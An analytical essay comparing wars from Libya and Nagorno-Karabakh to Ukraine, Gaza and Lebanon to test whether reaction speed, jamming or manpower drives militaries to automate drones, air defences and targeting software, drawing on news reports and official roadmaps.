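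The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the software misidentified one sortie in 4,500 as a missile, it would produce about as many false alarms as there were missiles. The board also blamed unreliable identification equipment and poor data sharing between air defense systems, so automation was only part of the problem.

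Patriot succeeded at its main task. It engaged all nine missiles, and none caused damage. But two of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft.

Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if the rules require human control. After 1991, the Army shortened training and staffed its crews with less experienced soldiers. Their job also became harder in one respect, because they had to watch a screen for hours and then intervene within seconds, which people are bad at. A general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

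As an immediate remedy, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defense, and required its own approval for each shot. Hawley says ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for this to work. No more came during the campaign, so the slower procedure was never tested against them. The board recommended giving operators more control, but Hawley still thinks near-autonomous operation is necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once.

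### Interceptor drones and faster Shaheds

Ukraine has had to defend against far larger numbers of slower weapons. Russia's Geran-2, its version of the Iranian Shahed-136, is propeller-driven and flies at up to about 185 kilometers an hour. Ukraine's cheap interceptor drones, such as the roughly $2,300 Sting, fly at about 300 kilometers an hour. A pilot who starts 3 kilometers behind a Geran-2 closes at 32 meters per second and catches it in about a minute and a half, which is enough time for a person to steer and decide.

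Interceptors have worked well at this speed. DroneXL's *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones* (2026), citing The Economist, reports that Ukraine destroyed 1,704 Shaheds in January 2026, 70 percent of them with interceptors. The Sting was ahead of more expensive, semi-autonomous rivals. Combined defenses stopped about 95 percent of propeller-driven drones at their peak, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). If pilots' reaction speed had been the main obstacle, the semi-autonomous models should have had a clearer advantage.

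Russia responded with jet-powered drones. The Geran-4 can reach 500 kilometers an hour and the Geran-5 600. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (2026) reports that Ukrainian air defenses recorded about 180 jet-powered drones in all of 2025 and roughly 1,500 in July 2026.

An interceptor that flies at 300 kilometers an hour can't catch a 500-kilometer-an-hour drone from behind, whether a person or software is steering. A Ukrainian squadron commander with the call sign Ramzes blamed the interceptors' speed and batteries, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine's drone hunters can't keep up with Russia's fastest drones* (2026). The limit is the aircraft rather than human reactions, and Ukraine has responded largely with faster aircraft, including the jet-powered Alexa Spatium interceptor, which entered service in August 2026.

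Even a modest increase in an interceptor's speed can help, because jet-powered drones burn too much fuel to fly at full speed all the way. The Ukrainian company Skyfall told Janes (2026) that these drones' peak speed averages around 400 kilometers an hour, while its new interceptor reaches 370. If the target slows to 330, an interceptor 2 kilometers behind it can catch up in 3 minutes, using 18.5 kilometers of its 30-kilometer range.

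A slower interceptor can also wait ahead of the drone and meet it head-on. They then close the last kilometer in about 5 seconds, as calculated earlier, and the interceptor gets one attempt. Onboard guidance's speed advantage matters here. Oleksii Kolesnyk, director of the Ukrainian company Reactive Drones, told Euromaidan Press that target tracking and final homing also reach their technical limits at these speeds, so faster aircraft alone won't solve the problem.

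### What the interception rates measure

Published rates don't show how much onboard guidance adds, because nobody has published rates for the same interceptor with guidance on and off. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia eyes faster Shahed drones* (2026) gives AI-guided interceptors a success rate of over 60 percent. That figure and the 95 percent for propeller-driven drones probably count different things. If each interceptor succeeds 60 percent of the time and crews send three at each target, they stop 94 percent of targets, assuming independent attempts.

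The share of jet-powered drones that Ukraine stops varies widely. In early October 2026, President Zelensky said it was usually 50 to 55 percent and sometimes 60, according to RBC-Ukraine's *У Києві встановили 12 турелей зі ШІ проти реактивних "Шахедів"* (2026). Days earlier, the Air Force had reported a record 84 percent, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). The record covers a single day and includes drones that Ukraine jammed.

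Automation doesn't fully explain the days when Ukraine's air defense does well. Zelensky said in late August that combat aircraft were now the main protection against jet-powered drones, and conventional missiles could already hit them. But a missile can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The drones' speed threatens the effectiveness of Ukraine's cheaper defenses, so part of the apparent demand for faster reactions is a demand for cheaper interceptions.

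### Machine guns that aim themselves

By October 2026, Ukraine had installed at least 12 automated gun turrets in Kyiv and planned eight more in the surrounding region. The turret, called Sky Sentinel, carries a heavy machine gun. Radar gives the turret a drone's rough position, and a camera then finds the drone. Software tracks it, allows for wind and calculates where to aim.

Even a gunner who reacted instantly would find it hard to aim. If a bullet averages 600 meters per second, it needs 2.5 seconds to cover the gun's maximum range of about 1,500 meters. A drone at 600 kilometers an hour travels more than 400 meters in that time, so the gunner has to aim that far ahead of it. For a Geran-2, the distance is about 130 meters. The computer's advantage is therefore partly that it reacts faster and partly that it better predicts where the drone will be.

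Mobile fire groups, gun crews that drive to where they expect drones, also have less time to react. Jet-powered drones can cut their reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*. Higher speed explains only part of that drop, since going from 185 to 600 kilometers an hour over the same distance would cut a minute to 18 or 19 seconds. The rest presumably comes from seeing the drone later, for example because it is flying low. One gunner told The Kyiv Independent that a crew had only "five or six seconds" against low-flying Shaheds and that more radar would help. Detecting a 600-kilometer-an-hour drone 5 kilometers farther away would add 30 seconds.

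Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for Ukraine's Air Force, had doubted that the turrets could hit fast targets. In Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones*, Ihnat says that their combat results were convincing. The Air Force has not published how many drones the turrets engaged and missed.

Accounts differ on whether a person must authorize the turret to fire. According to Kyiv Post, the developers told UNITED24 Media in 2025 that the turret detects, tracks and fires "all autonomously". ITC.ua's *Hunter of Shahed* says that the computer replaced a "too-slow human" but that a person must authorize firing. Both could be true if the turret can fire without authorization but the military doesn't allow it.

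A person may have time to approve the shot before the drone comes into range. At 600 kilometers an hour, a drone heading straight for the turret crosses its firing range in 9 seconds. But if radar detects the drone 5 kilometers away, there are 21 seconds before it comes into range, which is enough for a 10-second approval. Drones also tend to slow down near the target to steer accurately, as Air Force reserve officer Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi points out in NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026). Speed is therefore a stronger reason to have software aim the gun than to let it fire without approval.

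### Gunners, mass raids and the interceptor's own link

Sky Sentinel seems to have been developed for reasons besides the speed of jet-powered drones. Ukraine was already testing the turret in combat in May 2025, when such drones were rare. UNITED24 Media attributes the need for it to the scale of Russian raids, which involved more than 63,000 attack drones in the first nine months of 2026, or about 230 a day. A reusable turret costs about $150,000, roughly as much as one jet-powered drone.

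Large raids strain air defense crews even when each drone is slow. An earlier Euromaidan Press report said the interception rate had fallen from over 95 percent to 84 percent, which Ukrainian sources attributed to concentrated swarms and drones flying higher. One drone was flying at 4,300 meters, far above the turret's range. More crews could handle more drones without automation, but Ukraine is short of soldiers. hromadske's *Ukraine's private air defense group downs jet-powered Shahed drone* reports that the country has allowed private air defense groups to help without burdening combat units.

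A turret also doesn't get tired during raids that last until morning. Fatigue is less of a reason to use turrets against jet-powered drones, which Ihnat told the Kyiv Independent sometimes made up two-thirds of the drones Russia launched during the day.

Large numbers of drones and high speeds each make the other harder to defend against. Colonel Oleksandr Saienko, a former Ukrainian brigade commander, told Euromaidan Press that against targets flying at 500 to 700 kilometers an hour, a delay of "several dozen seconds" may make interception impossible. His concern is the whole process of detecting a drone, identifying it and assigning a weapon. An experienced officer might do this quickly for a single drone. But if there are 100, several of them decoys or slow models not worth a missile, software that sorts the targets could save more time than software that fires the weapon.

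Radio links matter in air defense too. Interceptors over Kyiv are far from Russian jammers on the ground, but Ukraine jams Russian drones in the same airspace and could disrupt its own interceptors, as happened to Jajcay's attack drones. In October 2026, restrictions on American satellite services threatened Ukraine's progress against jet-powered drones, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026). If interceptor crews depend on satellite links, they have a reason besides reaction speed to want onboard guidance.

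At the front, jamming has contributed indirectly to automated defense. Jammers can't stop fiber-optic drones, so soldiers have to shoot them down. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops AI-Controlled Turrets to Shoot Down Drones Using Fiber Optics* (2026) reports that more than ten units were using a new turret for this by May. The software finds the drone, tracks it and aims, and the operator pushes a button to fire. Fiber-optic drones are no faster than radio drones, so the turret wasn't a response to faster targets. But reaction time matters because the defender has only seconds to shoot an attack drone that can't be jammed.

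### Why defense is a poor guide to attack

A turret with a range of 1,500 meters covers about 7 square kilometers and fires only into the air. Anything flying toward a Kyiv power plant at 500 kilometers an hour is very probably a weapon, because Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in 2022. Speed, height and direction are enough to identify most threats. A military truck on a road behind the front looks and moves much like a civilian one, so an attack drone has to rely on finer details, which dust, paint or a tarpaulin can hide.

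Errors and delays also have different consequences in air defense and in attacks. A turret that mistakes a bird for a Shahed wastes ammunition, while an attack drone that mistakes a civilian van for a military one kills its passengers. If a turret fires too late, the power plant is hit, whereas an army that postpones an attack on a parked truck usually loses only an opportunity. An army can therefore, without contradiction, let software fire at incoming drones and require human approval for attacks. Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026).

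These advantages disappear when the sky fills with other aircraft. Patriot's targets in 2003 were also supposed to be distinctive. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defense, examines the shootdowns of the Iranian airliner in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020. Over Kyiv today, the aircraft most at risk from a mistake are Ukraine's own fighters and interceptors. Any interception also scatters debris that puts people below in some danger, and officials tell residents to stay away from windows.

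### Will attack drones have to react faster too?

Defenders of the speed argument can reply that automated defenses will put attackers under the same time pressure. Suppose a turret fires at an FPV drone from 400 meters away, and the bullets average 700 meters per second, so they arrive in 0.57 seconds. If the drone can detect the shot and accelerate sideways at 1 g, a pilot with a total delay of 0.25 seconds can move it about half a meter before the bullets arrive. Software that reacts in 0.04 seconds can move it about 1.4 meters, which is much more likely to save a small drone.

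A simpler option for the attacker is to have the drone weave unpredictably the whole way. This makes the turret's aim worse without the drone having to react to anything, and a pilot or a very basic program can do it. Weaving makes the attack slower and less accurate, however, so software that dodges only when necessary would still be useful.

So far, Russia has mostly responded to interceptors by making its drones faster. RBC-Ukraine lists evasive maneuvers, very low flight and higher speed as Russia's possible countermeasures and calls speed the most practical. Serhii Beskrestnov estimated that slow Shaheds are no longer worthwhile for Russia once Ukraine intercepts more than 70 to 80 percent of them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia turns to 500-km/h Geran-4 jet drones to outrun Kyiv's cheap interceptors*. Faster drones give defenders less time to react without requiring any more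 autonomy themselves.

Russia has also given many of its fastest drones a human operator. Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026) reports that jet-powered Shaheds often carry radio-control modules, which let an operator make interception harder by changing the route in flight. Russia was using the modules to make up for the loss of Starlink. Adding a pilot to the fastest drones would make little sense if combat against Ukraine's air defenses had become too fast for people.

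A few signs suggest change in the other direction. Some Shaheds now avoid searchlights, according to The Kyiv Independent, and a variant of the Geran-4 reportedly uses machine vision for targeting. RBC-Ukraine also mentions AI that corrects a drone's trajectory. But a remote operator could steer around a searchlight, and machine vision helps a drone find its target after losing its link. Ukrainian interceptors have also brought down an AI Molniya, so removing the pilot isn't enough to protect a slow drone. Clearer evidence would be an attack drone that dodges interceptors on its own while its pilot still has a good connection, and no investigator has yet described one.

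## Evidence from other wars

The war in Ukraine combined heavy jamming, a shortage of soldiers and an enormous demand for cheap weapons, so it is hard to tell which made armies want autonomy. Other recent wars had a different mix of these conditions. If jamming is the main cause, autonomy should be more common in wars with more jamming.

### Libya, 2020

The best-known claim that a drone attacked people on its own comes from Libya's civil war. In April 2019, forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-backed government. His drones and aircraft controlled the sky over most of the country, and his Pantsir air defense systems easily shot down the government's Turkish TB2 drones. Turkey then sent frigates, air defense missiles, military advisers and a jamming system called Koral to support the government. On March 27, 2020, government forces went on the offensive.

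One paragraph of the UN's 548-page *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) describes supply convoys and retreating soldiers under attack from armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a 7-kilogram quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM. It can fly for 30 minutes and has a range of 10 kilometers. The Panel wrote that such weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

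A drone can attack without a data connection and still not select its own target. It might fly to coordinates that a person had entered, a capability STM advertised in a 2018 video, or finish its dive at a vehicle that an operator had already picked, as VGI-9 does. It would be selecting a target only if it searched an area and chose something in it. The Panel seems to have meant this, since it used the word "find", but it identified no specific strike and did not explain how it knew which mode the crews had used.

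The Panel's "or" also means that remotely piloted TB2s could have made all of the attacks. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the Panel did not say for certain that autonomous weapons killed anyone. An article in The Verge, reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, says that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the attacks, but the Panel used those words to describe the Pantsir systems.

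Even the date of the attack is uncertain. Autonomous weapons scholars Bode and Watts (2023) write that the Panel placed it in March 2020, but the Panel gave no date for any Kargu-2 strike, only March 27 as the start of the offensive. It listed the drone's delivery under May 27, but that is the day it identified the transfer, so the drones could have arrived earlier. For its account of the fighting, the Panel relied on confidential military sources, UN reporting, published studies, its own analysis and social media.

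STM denied the claim. Its chief executive said in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target "unless an operator pushes the button". Ismail Demir, then Turkey's head of defense procurement, also rejected it, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. But STM had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and software that used deep learning. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), Bode and Watts conclude that STM probably changed its description of the drone after the UN report, but not the drone's abilities. STM's public statements would look the same whether it exaggerated those abilities in 2018 to win orders or understated them in 2021 to avoid a scandal.

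Two researchers interviewed by The Verge read the evidence differently. Zachary Kallenborn thought the Panel "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London agreed that crews could use the Kargu-2 autonomously but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". The evidence better supports McDonald's view. As Kallenborn also noted, a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not it is operating autonomously, so photographs of wreckage can't show which mode was used, though flight records or the crew's testimony might.

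The Panel also listed the transfer of a Harpy, the Israeli radar-hunting drone, to the government side in an entry dated April 6, 2020. The Harpy received far less attention, though nobody disputes that it can choose which radar to hit. The Panel named no supplier, and the list doesn't show whether anyone launched a Harpy at a Pantsir.

#### Whose links failed

The Panel attributed both the jamming it described and the autonomous weapons, including the Kargu-2, to the government side. The government side's Koral jamming system "neutralized" Haftar's armed and reconnaissance drones, so Haftar had the stronger reason to want weapons that work without a link to an operator. But his side responded to jamming in other ways. Its Pantsir crews sometimes tracked targets with cameras instead of radar, and in May 2020 it received crewed MiG-29 and Su-24 jets.

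Lost links could still have been a problem for the government. Its own jammers might have interfered with its drones, as sometimes happened to Jajcay's team. Distance could also have broken the link, since a convoy retreating at 60 kilometers an hour needs only 10 minutes to travel the Kargu-2's full range, and the signal could drop sooner over low ground. The Panel didn't discuss either problem.

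Speed helped the government, but the Panel attributed that speed to people. Turkish advisers improved planning, and government units could respond to events faster than Haftar's, which had to clear every military decision at the highest level. Letting more junior people decide gave the government the kind of advantage Boyd described.

### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020, and the radar hunters

Later that year, Azerbaijan defeated Armenia in a 44-day war over the Nagorno-Karabakh region. European Security & Defence (2021) calls it the first modern war decided mainly by unmanned weapons, and says the two that dominated were the remotely piloted TB2 and the Israeli Harop. The Harop is a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it or its operator finds a target, then flies into it and explodes.

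The Harop descends from the Harpy, which its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, developed in the 1980s and 1990s. The Harpy recognizes a radar by comparing incoming signals with frequencies its crew stored before launch, and it can search for up to nine hours. If the radar switches off, the drone can break off its dive and go back to circling.

A weapon that homes in on radar signals selects its own targets, but it doesn't need recent AI to do so. A military radar broadcasts a distinctive signal, whereas a camera system has to work out from shape and color whether an object is a truck. Kallenborn gave the example of a child walking down a street. Image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier, but the child wouldn't be carrying a high-powered radar.

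Neither jamming nor human reaction speed explains the early Harpy's design very well. It had no camera to show a person what it had found, and according to Bode and Watts, its maker added a data link only in the early 2000s.

When better sensors and links became available, the manufacturer gave the operator more to do. The Harop, unveiled in 2009, has a camera and a two-way link, so its operator can change its route, inspect a target on video, and approve or call off the attack. This also made the weapon useful against targets that transmit nothing, such as tanks. The change is consistent with the lost-link explanation, but it would be unexpected if faster combat steadily pushed people out of attacks.

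The Harop also kept the older radar-seeking method. According to Defence Blog's *Azerbaijan's loitering munition spotted during military exercises*, the drone can either home in on radio emissions by itself or attack a target that an operator picks from the video. Asia Times reports that electronic jamming cannot stop it in the autonomous mode. This resistance to jamming is a reason to switch modes when the link is poor, though radar-seeking was already decades old.

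It is unclear which mode Azerbaijan used. CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh* reports that drones and loitering munitions destroyed tanks and advanced S-300 air defense systems. According to another Asia Times article, Azerbaijan claimed during the war that it had hit an S-300 with a Harop, and Armenia denied it. An S-300 uses radar, so the Harop could have found it without an operator, but an operator could also have recognized its large launchers on video.

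RUSI's *The Democratisation of Precision Strike in the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* notes that Azerbaijan's defense ministry published many videos of drone strikes. Those drones had a working video link, so a person could have been choosing the target. As with the Hornet videos from Ukraine, the published sample overrepresents piloted strikes.

Weak air defenses may explain the TB2's success against Armenia just as well as weak jamming does. The aircraft depends on its link, so its success suggests that Armenia couldn't jam drones effectively. This fits the lost-link explanation, which predicts that remote control does well where jamming is weak. But Armenia was also poor at shooting drones down. IRSEM, a research institute of the French defense ministry, judged that the older missile systems defending Nagorno-Karabakh were hardly a threat to them. In Libya, the TB2 had failed until Turkey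 changed the balance in the air, and the main danger to it there was the Pantsir's missiles.

The Harop was used again in May 2025, when India and Pakistan fought for four days. India said it had attacked Pakistani air defense radars. Pakistan's military said it had brought down 25 Harops by "soft-kill" and "hard-kill" means, which refer to electronic interference and to gunfire or missiles. If interference brought some down, those drones must have relied on a link or on satellite navigation. India said that Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones across the border in one night, and that the first wreckage suggested they were Songars, a Turkish model. Both governments were trying to look successful, and neither showed whether any Harop had chosen a radar to attack without an operator's input.

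### Gaza: more targets, not faster reflexes

Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, provides the strongest evidence that a military used software to speed up decisions about whom to attack. The software, which did not run on drones, analyzed intelligence data and proposed targets, which officers could approve for attack by aircraft or other weapons.

One system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), proposed mainly buildings. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine had produced 100 in one day, about 730 times the earlier rate. Human analysis had taken nearly all of the time needed to produce a target, so by the share-of-cycle test, automating it could shorten the process far more than removing a 10-second approval would shorten an FPV attack.

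Another system, Lavender, proposed people as targets. Six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine and Local Call, in an investigation published in April 2024, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorizing an attack, mainly to check that the target was male. According to the officers, the military knew from a sample check that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, which would mean about 3,700 people were marked by mistake if that rate held for the whole list.

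The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person was one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, who had to check independently that each target met the legal definition and the military's own rules. The dispute is partly about what the software did and partly about how carefully officers checked its output. Neither the written rules nor the accounts of six anonymous officers can establish how long officers across all units spent checking each name.

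The officers said the military often attacked people at home at night, where a suspected militant might stay for hours. If they are right, officers did not usually need to decide within 20 seconds to catch the target. An officer could often have spent an hour on the evidence and still been in time, unlike the crew of a ship's gun under missile attack.

In Gaza, the limits were the number of reviewers and the number of targets commanders wanted. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At one hour each, 100 officers working eight-hour days would need a little over six weeks, which is slow for a military at war, but more officers would shorten it. Officers told +972 Magazine and Local Call that their superiors constantly pressed them for more targets.

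The evidence from Gaza therefore supports a claim about the pace of a whole campaign, which is different from the claim that combat outpaces human reactions. A military that can find and approve hundreds of targets a day can keep bombing when one that relies on human analysts would run out of targets. Commanders may value that because an enemy under constant attack has less time to recover. Pursuing this faster pace also leads to a different kind of automation. In Gaza, software took over much of the search for targets, and a person still approved each one, however briefly. Jamming had no part in this because the analysts weren't controlling a drone.

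### Lebanon, 2026

The war in Lebanon comes closer to testing how a force responds when its enemy jams well. Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed group, attacked Israel on March 2, 2026, days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. C4ISRNET (2026) reports that fiber-optic drones appeared in Lebanon soon afterward and Hezbollah released its first video of one attacking an Israeli tank in late March. A photograph in Associated Press' *Hezbollah adopts a new weapon* (2026) shows a drone and its tangled cable in a backyard in the Israeli town of Kiryat Shmona on April 13.

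Fiber-optic drones quickly became Hezbollah's main weapon against Israeli troops in southern Lebanon. *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops* (Crissy, 2026) dates this to the mid-April ceasefire, after which both sides kept fighting. By early May, the Israeli military had confirmed that explosive drones had killed two soldiers and a civilian contractor (AFP, *Hezbollah's fibre-optic drones pose new challenge for Israel*, 2026). A month later, DroneXL (2026) reported that fiber-optic drones had killed at least ten soldiers and one civilian since April.

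Israel had relied mainly on jamming to defend against small drones, so Hezbollah kept the human pilot but replaced the radio link with a cable, which can't be jammed. Mallo, Shalev and Liebermann describe a video in which a drone flies between bombed-out buildings and its operator sees an Israeli tank with soldiers standing beside it. The operator may be more than 20 kilometers away. These accounts contain no mention of software choosing a target or steering the final dive.

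Hitting most of the reported targets would not have required fast reflexes from a pilot either. The targets include a tank, soldiers at their positions and an Israeli Iron Dome air defense battery, though DW's *Cheap attack drones break through Israel's Iron Dome* (2026) describes the video of the battery as unverified. As in Ukraine, reaction time matters more to the soldiers under attack than to the pilots. DW's *Hezbollah hits back with drones in Israel's Lebanon war* (2026) reports that Israeli officials saw no simple way to stop the drones.

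Hezbollah also had little need to save labor. It claimed just over 70 attacks with explosive drones between early March and mid-August, or about three a week, which a few good pilots can manage. Ukraine recorded more than 200,000 strikes in June alone. Hezbollah's drones reportedly cost $300 to $400 each, but that estimate probably leaves out the cable or uses an older price, given what Ukraine was paying for fiber in 2026.

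Avoiding detection explains the choice of cable almost as well as jamming does. Yehoshua Kalisky, an Israeli researcher quoted by Mallo and colleagues, wrote that without an electronic signature it is impossible to discover where the drones were launched. That matters to Hezbollah's crews because Israel hunts the people behind the attacks. In August, it killed a commander who it said had been involved in drone launches. As in Ukraine, the use of cable drones in Lebanon doesn't show whether crews chose them to resist jamming or to avoid detection.

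Lebanon is not fully independent evidence either. Hezbollah could copy the cable-guided drones that Russia and Ukraine had spent almost two years improving, and Israeli troops inside Lebanon were within the drones' range. A group that had to hit moving trucks 80 kilometers away might have chosen a different weapon.

### Comparing the conflicts

Lebanon and Nagorno-Karabakh both fit the lost-link explanation. Azerbaijan's piloted drones did well against an enemy that couldn't stop their signals, and Hezbollah responded to strong jamming by controlling drones through a cable. Neither case shows that jamming leads to autonomy, and Lebanon shows that it may not if the attacker has a cable long enough to reach the target. Libya fits the explanation poorly because the side that reportedly used autonomous drones was also the side that did the jamming. There is no good evidence from any of these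 wars that an attacker removed the pilot because the pilot reacted too slowly.

A handful of wars is too few to isolate one cause, especially when the combatants' resources differed. Azerbaijan could afford advanced Israeli weapons, while Hezbollah assembled small drones in workshops. Turkey supplied the TB2 to the winning side in both Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, so those cases partly reflect one country's industry and exports. STM was also advertising an autonomous mode two years before the fighting near Tripoli, and the Harpy's designers were at work before Azerbaijan was independent. Jamming during a war can influence which mode a crew uses, but it cannot explain why a manufacturer had already built that mode.

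The table includes Ukraine for comparison.

| Conflict | Jamming | Function automated | Who chose the target | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Libya, 2020** | Effective against Haftar's drones; effect on the Kargu-2 unknown | Possibly target selection | An operator, according to STM; possibly software, according to the UN Panel | Poor; no identified autonomous strike |
| **Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020** | Too weak to stop remotely piloted TB2s | Navigation, and target selection in the Harop's radar-seeking mode | Pilots for the TB2; operators or software for the Harop | Good on which weapons Azerbaijan used, poor on the Harop's mode |
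| **Gaza, from 2023** | Irrelevant to the target lists | Proposing targets | Officers approved the software's proposals, some reportedly in about 20 seconds | Detailed but anonymous accounts, which the Israeli military disputes |
| **India–Pakistan, May 2025** | Claimed by Pakistan; extent unknown | Navigation, and possibly target selection by Harops | Unknown | Poor; rival governments' claims |
| **Lebanon, 2026** | Strong, but useless against cable | None reported | Pilots | Good on the use of cable, limited on hit rates |
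| **Ukraine, since 2022** | Heavy on both sides | Navigation, terminal guidance and, in a few drones, target selection | Usually pilots | Extensive but uneven |

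## What militaries say, plan and buy

Officials who explain why they want autonomy often have programs to defend, and officers may describe hopes rather than policy. A stated reason is more convincing if it also appears in the tests a product must pass before a ministry buys it.

### Reasons in official plans

The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011), a 25-year plan for uncrewed vehicles, gives three of the rival explanations in one sentence. It calls for more autonomy to reduce the manpower burden, the reliance on constant high-speed links and the time that decisions take. The chapter on autonomy mentions enemy jamming only as one of several conditions, along with caves and water, that make outside control difficult.

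The planners gave far more space to manpower. The Air Force wanted to keep 65 combat air patrols going around the clock, which required 1,750 pilots, or about 27 per patrol. Its chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, said this growth could not continue and that automation should reduce the number of people needed to fly the aircraft and to process what they collected.

Later American documents have a different emphasis. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, stressed endurance, less exposure to danger and a lighter mental load for operators. In 2016, the board listed six problems that autonomy could ease, with the need for rapid decisions first and intermittent communications third. ExecutiveGov quotes the board's hope that faster decisions would let the United States "act inside an adversary's operations cycle", which is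 almost exactly Boyd's idea. The abstract of the study, *Defense Science Board Summer Study on Autonomy* (David, Nielsen and Llorens), also mentions keeping soldiers out of harm's way.

In its roadmap for fiscal years 2017 to 2042, the US Department of Defense wanted one operator to supervise several machines. It also wanted machines to perform tasks that require decisions faster than human reaction time, and gave missile defense as the example. The US Department of the Navy's *Strategic Roadmap for Unmanned Systems* lists savings in personnel as the first advantage and a faster decision cycle as the last.

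In *Smart weapons*, a 2026 statement written during a war with heavy jamming, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence explains that computer vision lets a drone find its position without satellites and continue to a target after electronic warfare has cut its link. The ministry also expects AI to shorten the time from finding a target to destroying it.

The table counts a reason if the writers give it where they introduce the benefits of autonomy or uncrewed systems, such as in a summary, an opening letter or the main section on autonomy. A repeated reason counts only once. "Lost links" includes jammed satellite navigation, but not warnings that existing drones can be jammed, unless the writers propose autonomy as a solution.

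| Document | Faster decisions | Lost links | Fewer or less busy operators | Lower cost | Less danger to soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pentagon roadmap, 2011** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Defense Science Board, 2012** | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Defense Science Board, 2016** | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **Pentagon roadmap, fiscal 2017–2042** | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
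| **US Navy roadmap** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Ukraine's defense ministry, 2026** | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Total** | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

Speed is the only reason that appears in all six documents, and it appears twice as often as lost links. This supports the speed explanation, at least as an account of what planners believe.

However, which reason leads depends on how the documents are counted. If each document counts only toward the reason it puts first, speed and manpower get two each, while endurance and lost signals get one each. The documents are also not independent, since the Pentagon's later roadmap supports its claim about decisions faster than human reaction time by citing the Defense Science Board's 2016 study.

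Danger scores almost as high as speed, but it is mainly a reason to take people out of the vehicle, which remote control already does. Danger becomes a reason for autonomy only when the enemy can find and kill the remote pilot, as Russia's Rubicon center tries to do.

### Planning for wars without jamming

The low count for lost links partly reflects the wars that American planners had in mind. In 2012, the co-chairs of the Defense Science Board's study noted that most experience with uncrewed systems came from "benign threat environments with unchallenged air superiority". They advised program managers to consider these systems' vulnerability to jamming. They also thought the military underused automatic return to base, a function that already worked. It brings back a drone that has lost communications, but the drone abandons its mission.

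When American planners did worry about interference, they looked mainly for better signals. In its communications chapter, the US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2013-2038* discusses laser links, which had already worked over more than 50 kilometers, and antennas that send data along several paths at once. It also describes a more jam-resistant satellite navigation signal, which new equipment had to use from fiscal year 2017. One research program aimed to use extremely cold atoms to measure a vehicle's movement so precisely that it would need no outside signal. Only that last idea would make the vehicle more autonomous, and only in navigation.

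The American company Skydio designed its X2 reconnaissance drone around US military requirements from the early 2010s, when the military expected to fight in places like Iraq and Afghanistan. The drone used fixed radio frequencies. Skydio's staff told CSIS that it lost communications under Russian jamming in Ukraine and gave the company a bad reputation among soldiers. Requirements written for wars without jamming can therefore be a poor guide to what an army will want once it faces jamming.

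### Speed for analysts, jamming for drones

Ukrainian officials give different reasons for automating different functions. Mykhailo Fedorov said as defense minister, "We must be faster than the enemy at every stage," when discussing a new AI center that would analyze combat data and improve the ministry's internal processes, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine builds AI-driven defense ecosystem as over 200 companies develop drone technologies*. The ministry also says its software detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment visible in the military's video streams, taking 2.2 seconds per item.

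Software of this kind shortens the engagement cycle without making any drone react faster. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that it could take about 20 minutes to go from detecting a target to a possible attack early in the war, and that some stages now take under two minutes. Because the first figure covers the whole process and the second covers only some stages, they don't show that the process has become ten times faster. But even a modest reduction in the total time would be larger than the fraction-of-a-second difference in reaction time between a pilot and steering software.

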